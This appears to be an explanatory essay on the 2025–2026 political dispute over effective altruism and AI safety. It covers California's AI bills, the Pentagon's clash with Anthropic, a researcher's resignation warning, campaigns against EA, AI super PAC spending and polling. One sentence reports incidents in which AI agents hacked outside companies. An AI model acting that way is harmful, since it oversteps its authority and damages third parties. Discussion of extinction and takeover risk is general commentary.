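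The argument about open weights was the most serious. A developer can't supervise a copy on a stranger's computer, so the threat of a lawsuit could make developers cautious about publishing weights at all. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control and by making anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model responsible for the new version. The opponents' other arguments would apply to many state laws. California had regulated car emissions more strictly than the rest of the country for decades, and drivers had not left the state as a result.

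Each side accused the other of having a financial interest. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tested AI systems, and critics pointed out that the bill's audits might bring it customers. He gave up his stake that July. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote an influential article against the bill while Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her startup.

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought the rules should depend on whether a system was used in risky settings. His reasons suggest that he wanted a broader law, although most of the bill's opponents wanted a narrower one or none. Lobbying by companies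 and members of Congress may also have influenced him, but the veto message can't show how much.

Effective altruists should have had their best chance of controlling AI policy in California, where many of them live and Democrats hold large majorities. They and their allies got an ambitious bill through the legislature, which is more than most advocacy groups ever manage, but they could not get the governor to sign it.

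Newsom then asked Li and other experts to recommend a different approach. Their report, published in June 2025, favored openness about safety practices and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, a milder law that Newsom signed that September. The network still had some influence, since SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047. But SB 53 dropped the audits and the liability for catastrophe, and Li, one of the strongest critics of SB 1047, helped to shape it.

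### Do the donors create the belief?

Sacks's charge also concerns what experts and the public believe. People who are paid to study a danger have a reason not to conclude that it is small, because they might lose their jobs. A funder that looks for people who take AI catastrophe seriously will find them, and the researchers it turns down may move to other subjects. After some years the field will contain many people who think the danger is serious, even if no one was dishonest or changed their mind for money. The number of AI safety researchers who fear AI is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right.

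A better test is what people thought before they received the funding. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, nearly sixty years before EA existed. Hinton made his career at universities and Google, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio is a less clear example, because Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017. But he became publicly alarmed only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so the grant probably didn't cause his alarm.

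A 2023 survey suggests that concern about catastrophic risks from AI extends well beyond the people EA donors fund. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-term effects of AI. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Still, most of the respondents worked in ordinary AI research, where their careers depended on progress in the technology. The survey shows how researchers judge the risk, which does not establish that 5% is the right number.

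Experts who dismiss the danger can have a financial interest too, and AI companies employ far more researchers than Coefficient Giving funds. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the gap between Chinese and American public opinion on AI, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But when Ipsos asked a nearly identical question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the figures were 78% and 35%. Americans had become slightly more positive about AI during the years when the donors were spending the most. In the poll Sacks cited, people in Canada and the Netherlands were about as doubtful as Americans, which a campaign in Washington would not easily explain.

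Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. The Politico poll from September 2026 shows that fear of extinction is now also common. The donors may have helped spread it by funding research and advocacy, but by then the heads of the largest AI companies were giving similar warnings, so it would be very hard to work out how much of the public's fear came from the donors.

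## How is the dispute carried on in public?

Most of the public argument about effective altruism and AI takes place on X, in posts of a few lines. People argue at greater length in essays and manifestos, such as Amodei's and Andreessen's, and on podcasts. Goldman described how the administration launched its AI Action Plan as a live podcast, with help from All-In, which David Sacks co-hosts. Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for AI "accelerationists". Political advisers also write memos that are then leaked to reporters.

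### From anonymous accounts to official ones

The founders of e/acc deliberately used ridicule, and because they posted under pseudonyms, a failed joke did them little harm. In 2023 Andreessen joined in under his own name, calling the people who fear extinction a cult. Two years later Sacks used the insult "doomer" as a White House official. His phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" plays on President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex".

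By 2026, cabinet members were also making jokes about effective altruism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of Anthropic's "defective altruism", which keeps "altruism" and replaces "effective", the reverse of how e/acc formed its name.

Trump was inventing nicknames and calling accusations hoaxes years before anyone posted as Beff Jezos, so e/acc is not the only source of this style. Two slogans that the Pentagon used against EA in September 2026 rework Trump's lines. "Americanism, not effective altruism" echoes his 2016 convention promise of "Americanism, not globalism". A later post, that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", echoes his 2019 promise to Congress that America would never be a socialist country. E/acc and the investors who liked it probably helped to choose EA as the target.

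People mocked by an anonymous account can mock it back. Mockery from an official such as Hegseth has different consequences because he could also cancel a contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Hegseth responded on X by accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, according to *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Common Dreams reported him as saying that nobody who did business with the military could now do any business with Anthropic. His under secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*).

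Michael also made the serious argument that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a government that fights badly. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defense leaders had also been alarmed to realize how much they relied on Anthropic and that they might lose access.

This has little to do with effective altruism. Many people who have never heard of EA object to mass surveillance and to weapons that choose their own targets, the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. By bringing EA into it, Hegseth turned a disagreement over contract terms into one about Anthropic's loyalty to the country.

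A federal judge halted the designation in March. The judge wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and that punishing the company further was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, took the ruling as a sign that the fight had little to do with national security. An appeals panel disagreed with that view and upheld the label in September.

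In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a powerful new model made officials reconsider their attitudes to AI safety in the spring of 2026. But in July a senior Pentagon official attacked Dean Ball's views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), even though Ball had helped write Trump's own AI Action Plan before joining OpenAI.

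### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He added that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt".

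The thread had more than 100 million views within days and 173 million by September 25. Others had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about resigning from Anthropic drew about a million in two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

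Lichtenberg attributed the difference mainly to timing. Americans had turned against new data centers that spring, so Coxon was writing for people who already resented AI companies. Lichtenberg also suggested an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim seems increasingly plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think he was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

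His colleagues' replies are more useful evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. A company about to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to advertise that one of its senior researchers thinks it has no plan, which weakens the common skeptical view that such warnings are advertising for a powerful product. Hubinger's estimate is only his opinion, but it makes it hard to believe that Coxon invented the fear.

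Coxon had limited evidence about Anthropic, where he had spent only four months of his three years at the two companies. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized him for not saying what people should do about the danger. That was a fair complaint about a post that alarmed so many people, and it didn't depend on his character.

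Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier attacked RAND's part in Biden's AI order, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei then published his essay on pacing, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slower development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had already asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

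### "The whole thing is a hoax"

Trump's first response was fairly mild. On September 13 he said "we can put guardrails" but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", Fortune reported. The next day he posted three times on Truth Social. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes him as calling the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. He declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change and, Scribner adds, to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

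A hoax is a deliberate deception, which is the least plausible explanation of what Coxon and Hubinger wrote. They may be badly mistaken, but Coxon gave up shares in a very valuable company to express these views. Trump also responded to a version of the fear that was easy to answer. The company heads had been worried by a series of incidents that had already happened, in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

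A week later Trump dismissed the warnings again, this time blaming "the same people that said, ‘We’ll all be dead’", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The best-known people warning about AI are computer scientists and the heads of AI companies, not the people who study the climate. People who have raised false alarms do deserve less trust the next time, but that isn't a reason to distrust a different group.

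A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" at about the same time as the hoax posts, and the White House reposted it. Michael told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On September 16 the Pentagon posted its picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption about never being an effective altruist country. Mathur (2026) describes the post in *P(doom)*, an article in a London student newspaper. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

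Most voters had never heard of EA, but Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attacked it to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. EA was a convenient target because its members are mostly young, white, male, highly educated and left-leaning, and some have argued for open borders. Attacking them is easier than telling most of the public that its fear is foolish. The administration was worried about China, and it also feared that a slowdown might hurt the stock market, which AI companies had been holding up.

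### The memo on effective altruism

In the week of September 21, a memo about EA began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it came from a political adviser to Trump who didn't work in the White House. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the people who built EA's network. His sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, appeared under the heading "The Anthropic knot."

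The family ties are real, but the memo exaggerates Amodei's role in the movement, which he didn't found and says he doesn't belong to. Anthropic's answer, in turn, understates its ties to EA. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said EA is "not a theme of the organization", which is hard to reconcile with how many of its first staff and funders came from the movement.

The adviser also accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". An article in Compact that July had described the belief more accurately, as the view that every sentient being has the same moral claim on us, which makes a foreigner's life count equally, not for more. Most people think they owe their own children something extra, so critics have a real disagreement with the stricter effective altruists. In practice, someone who pledges a tenth of their income to charity keeps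 the rest for their family and everything else.

The rest of the memo reads like a list of things conservatives dislike. The adviser brought up abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly tying the first three to Amodei. A source close to the administration told Axios that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". A senior official recalled that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump months earlier, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird".

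Hostility to EA extended beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

### From October to December

Trump had called for an "AI Force" to fight "doomers", and officials and executives spent a weekend competing to lead it, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026). On October 4, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump had chosen Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined.

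Between those two announcements, Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies on voluntary safety commitments. He had spent the month calling the danger a hoax in posts, so the posts were a poor guide to what his government would agree to.

The attacks continued anyway. By October 9 Trump was calling AI holdouts "THE ENEMY", as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*. Her article in The New American, a right-wing magazine, objected that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights, so by then some of the criticism was coming from Trump's own side of politics.

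Despite the campaign, the companies kept speaking out, and Amodei, Altman and Brockman all published new calls for restraint on November 30. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia by then. In July he had told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

### Johnston's study of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out whether the September backlash was spontaneous. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that criticizes AI companies over safety. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its lawsuit with Musk. Johnston therefore has a side in this dispute and a grievance against one of the companies.

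Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He picked out dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including these:

- Effective altruism is a "doomer cult".
- AI safety is a project of the "woke left".
- People shouldn't trust METR, an organization that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are.
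- Existing liability law can take the place of regulation.

All of these arguments were around before September, but Johnston found that the use of each one spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He thinks Amodei's essay explains the sudden interest in METR, presumably because Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. Johnston named the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Others had no known connection to the industry, including Brian Roemmele; Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger"; and a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss the fear of AI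 as the industry's own hype.

This is useful evidence about who was posting and when, but it can't show that anyone coordinated the posts. Johnston searched for attacks on AI safety and then studied the accounts that made them, so he had nothing to compare them with. If every kind of post about AI had tripled after Coxon's thread, attacks on safety advocates would have tripled too, without anyone organizing them. People with the same employers and opinions also tend to react similarly to the same news. The number of posts also doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

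Payments, shared drafts, orders, or identical wording from people who claimed to be writing independently would be much better evidence of coordination. Johnston had found something closer to that in January. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), he pointed out suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, all attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Even this only hints at coordination, since influencers often copy each other.

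His categories also mix insults, such as "doomer cult", with ordinary policy questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether liability law can replace regulation. Calling the liability question a line of attack makes the backlash look more uniformly hostile than it was.

Johnston admitted that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk, and that powerful interest groups on any side deserve skepticism. His main complaint was hypocrisy, because "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

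Leading the Future is open about running a campaign. In an earlier WIRED story, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, its representative accused "dark money doomer groups" of spreading misinformation and promised to "counter false narratives". Johnston asked whether the backlash was earnest skepticism or a coordinated campaign. It could easily be both, since people can organize to promote what they believe.

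### Guilt by association

The dispute over Humans First, a group that wants careful regulation of AI, shows how guilt by association works. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, speaks for the group, and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed its founding document. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. That was a reasonable question for a reporter, but Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* went much further, treating the EA connection as proof that Humans First was "a censorship vehicle". Sacks attacked the group on X in similar terms.

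If Humans First presents itself as a spontaneous conservative uprising, people deciding whether to join should know who started it and who pays for it. But its founders' friendships don't show whether it wants censorship. To show that it does, a critic would need to cite a Humans First proposal that would restrict speech. Bannon and Beck may also believe what they signed, regardless of who wrote it.

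Supporters of regulation use the same move. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) attacked Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, over undisclosed influencer ads on TikTok and Instagram. The complaint was a good one, because viewers had no way of knowing they were watching ads. The headline was less careful in naming OpenAI and Palantir as funders. According to WIRED, the super PAC lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its supporters, but a donation from either man is not a donation from his company. Andreessen Horowitz does support the super PAC as a firm.

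Each side also calls the other's funding "dark money", meaning political spending by donors whose names the public can't see. The term poorly describes the best-known money on either side, because super PACs have to report their donors and Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. It fits better when the money comes from a nonprofit that can keep its donors private.

### Cults and doomers

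People who call EA a cult usually mean that its members believe strange things with great confidence. But a cult's leaders also control members' lives and punish them for doubting or leaving, and outsiders can check whether this happens.

Effective altruists argue in public about nearly everything to do with AI, as polls on their own forum show. But critics are right that many AI safety researchers share friends, employers and one very large funder. A researcher who decides that the danger is small may find it awkward to tell colleagues, just as a venture capitalist might find it awkward to say at work that AI should slow down. These ties are a good reason to look for opinions from outside the group, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous, because an insular group can still be right.

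"Doomer" causes a different problem, because it covers people who agree on very little. Geoffrey Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Others think extinction is nearly certain, and some only want companies to report accidents. Refuting the most extreme of them does not answer the rest. Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly", although he thinks AI could cause human extinction.

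### Motives, and when a speaker's ties matter

In October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that safety groups took this as an attempt to intimidate them.

Safety advocates question motives too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine blamed opposition to regulation on "naked commercial interests" and an "ideological aversion to any kind of responsibility regime", in an industry that was driving society "toward a cliff". Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz do have money at stake, but Levine's description doesn't account for people with no financial stake who have read Hayek and think regulators will get AI wrong. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is similarly unfair,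 because it suggests that the companies don't care and ignores Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument, which may be wrong but deserves a reply.

As with companies, a speaker's financial ties matter when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Coxon was reporting what people inside two companies believe, which outsiders can't easily check, so it was worth asking what he had to gain. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) raised this question. Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, its main rival. That equity might have gained value if his post had hurt only Anthropic, but he accused both companies, and a law that slowed both would probably make it worth less. His financial ties therefore give little reason to suspect him and some reason to trust him.

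Jaan Tallinn told reporters he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was heading, while he stood to make potentially billions from Anthropic's share sale. He said he invests out of fear, not for profit. No outsider can verify that, and his shares would be just as valuable whatever his motive. It would be sensible to give some weight to his fear, which he held long before Anthropic existed, but much less to his opinion of whether Anthropic is a responsible company.

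Ties also matter when someone decides what other people hear. Platformer's columnist tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic before writing about the government's view of AI safety, so they can watch for what he might leave out. The influencers' viewers could not do this because the influencers did not disclose their ties.

Anyone can check Huang's argument that overreacting to "science fiction" could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position, so it matters little that his fortune comes from AI chips. It matters more when he calls extinction "complete nonsense", because he is asking people to trust his judgment of a danger that nobody can measure.

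### Treating every rule as a demand to stop

In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, the commentator James Erwin compares effective altruists to hippies who wanted America to destroy its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He bases this partly on EA's principle of helping all of humanity. But someone can value a Chinese child's life as much as an American one and still not want the Chinese government to control the most powerful AI. Many people who fear AI want tighter controls on selling chips to China than the Trump administration does. Erwin's charge is closer to the truth for those who would have American companies stop alone, though even they would say their aim is to avoid extinction, not to help China.

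A Washington Examiner headline made a related mistake that September. It read "Doomers worry AI is too powerful," while Trump understood that the real risk was AI that is "not powerful enough". The column, Doescher (2026), *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, appeared as the company heads were asking Washington both to regulate the industry and to slow it down. A person can want regulation without a slowdown, and can also worry about both of the headline's risks at once, as Amodei does when he asks for safety rules at home and chip controls against China.

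The surveillance objection is fair when made to someone who wants to stop AI development. Hodak warned of a surveillance state at the DealBook panel in response to Hendrycks's call for a pause. The same warning would make no sense as a reply to California's SB 53, because a state doesn't need to watch every computer to make a few large companies publish a safety plan.

People who favor caution add to the confusion, because "pacing" is as ambiguous as "pause". It can mean a short wait for tests or an international limit on how fast AI may improve. Sanders put a pause and a ban on superintelligence into the same bill. A senator who supports testing but opposes a ban can't tell from "slow down" which policy an advocate wants.

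## Have campaign money and messaging moved voters and lawmakers?

By November 6, 2026, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates for Congress, according to a tracker built on federal election filings and cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

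These sums are small for American politics. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts about $4 billion of outside spending in that year's House and Senate races, so the AI groups accounted for roughly 2%.

### Who paid

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

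The plan copies Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against a few critics of crypto, including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and took credit when Brown lost. Other members of Congress could then see that opposing the industry might put their seats at risk.

Public First, which started a few months after Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards and, like Leading the Future, has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The donation can still free up money for elections, because people who would have paid for the nonprofit's other work can give to the super PACs instead.

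Some smaller groups also took part. Alliance for a Better Future promotes AI and backs Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together try to defeat candidates they see as too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and Democratic campaign veterans lead Tomorrow Together.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups by September. That is over twice what the AI super PACs spent on candidates, probably because it includes gifts to nonprofits and money not yet spent. The filings can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that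 a watchdog thinks this broke disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores's race

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using the filings, puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, more than on any other House primary that year.

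Bores lost in June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, but it's hard to tell whether the attacks caused his loss. WDBO's *A Kennedy scion loses in a crowded New York City congressional primary* (2026) shows that voters had several well-known candidates to choose from, and roughly $17 million of the outside money came from groups other than the two AI networks. Bores also had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the attack ads may have lost him votes and the supportive ads may have won some back.

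Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but didn't get an opponent of regulation in his place. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### The November elections

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

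The table below combines results and sums from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and an allied group, $4.8 million for | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 for | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
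| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 for; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 for; Public First, $857,000 for his opponent | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado 8th District | Gabe Evans (R) | Public First, $600,000 against | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 for, in the primary | Lost |
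| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 for | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Estimates of the money behind Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, although Sataua considers Moskowitz's five-point win competitive, which would make it an exception. But a candidate's party predicted the result much better than their AI backers did. The Democrats backed by Public First won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, although both had promised stronger safeguards or at least drawn support from a group that wants them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from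 the 2026 midterm elections*, blames the Iran war and rising costs for the Republican defeat.

The same problem applies to the most impressive record of the year. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were ten targets, nine of them Republicans. Ordinary Democratic groups did about as well without focusing on AI. PaidForPolitics calculates that 91% of the general-election money from HMP, a large Democratic super PAC for House races, backed winners, compared with 4% for its Republican counterpart. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the Democratic wave can't explain his defeat.

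A high win rate can also come from choosing easy races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

### What the ads were about

Much of the industry's advertising had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who liked these ads were not endorsing light regulation of AI.

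Democrats, by contrast, often talked about the technology industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran ads about holding the industry accountable, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the new ads attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for the message without testing it first. The spending is good evidence that strategists expected the message to work, but they could have been wrong. Many of the ads were also about electricity bills, corruption or children rather than dangerous AI.

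Voters were clearest about data centers, rejecting the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Someone can vote against a data center because it is noisy or might raise their electricity bill, without thinking about whether AI could cause human extinction.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined the two in one question, so the result doesn't show which one voters had in mind. Even Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organization campaigns on AI safety, write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that AI's effect on the results for Congress is unclear, because more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

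### What voters think about AI

Three national polls from the autumn of 2026 asked about the danger more directly.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | How large a risk there is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, published October 8 | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |

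The first two results measure different things, though they look similar. People can be very concerned about a danger they think is unlikely, as most buyers of fire insurance are, so the 73% may include many who would call the risk small. AP-NORC's question is closest to the policy dispute, but "too fast" could refer to jobs, schools or chatbots as easily as to superintelligence. People who answer this way may want a pause, a testing law or just fewer AI features on their phones.

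Our World in Data compared five surveys in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in every one. AP-NORC also found that majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast. E/acc's central demand, that AI should be developed as fast as possible, therefore has little public support, although most people have probably never heard of e/acc.

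Few Americans have heard of effective altruism either. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 6,000 American adults in early 2022 and estimated that between 3% and 7% knew of it. The FTX collapse and the attacks of 2026 must have raised that share, but voters who first heard of EA from a Pentagon post may know only that the department dislikes it.

### Did the attacks on EA change opinion?

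Forlini wrote in late September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking EA, and cited the Politico poll, though a single poll can't show growth. Johnston cites better evidence from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, suggesting that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week that month than in the previous year. This measures how much AI mattered to people, not which side they were on.

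Even if concern rose after the attacks, the attacks may not have caused the increase. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and the company heads' calls for a slowdown came before them, and officials started their campaign largely because people were already alarmed.

The attacks could have worked even as concern rose. Suppose 55% of people were worried at the start of September, and Coxon's warning alone would have raised that to 68%. If the attacks persuaded five percent of the public not to worry, a poll would find 63%. The eight-point rise would make the attacks seem to have backfired, even though they had reduced concern by five points. These numbers are invented, but comparing polls from before and after the attacks can't rule out such an effect. Pollsters could test for it by showing the Pentagon's posts to a random half of a sample and asking everyone the same questions afterward.

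The AP-NORC result limits how effective the campaign can have been. Weeks after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. He may have persuaded some of them that a takeover won't happen, but he hadn't persuaded most of them to welcome the current pace of development.

### The attempts to block state laws

The industry's main request in Washington has been federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defense bill, but failed.

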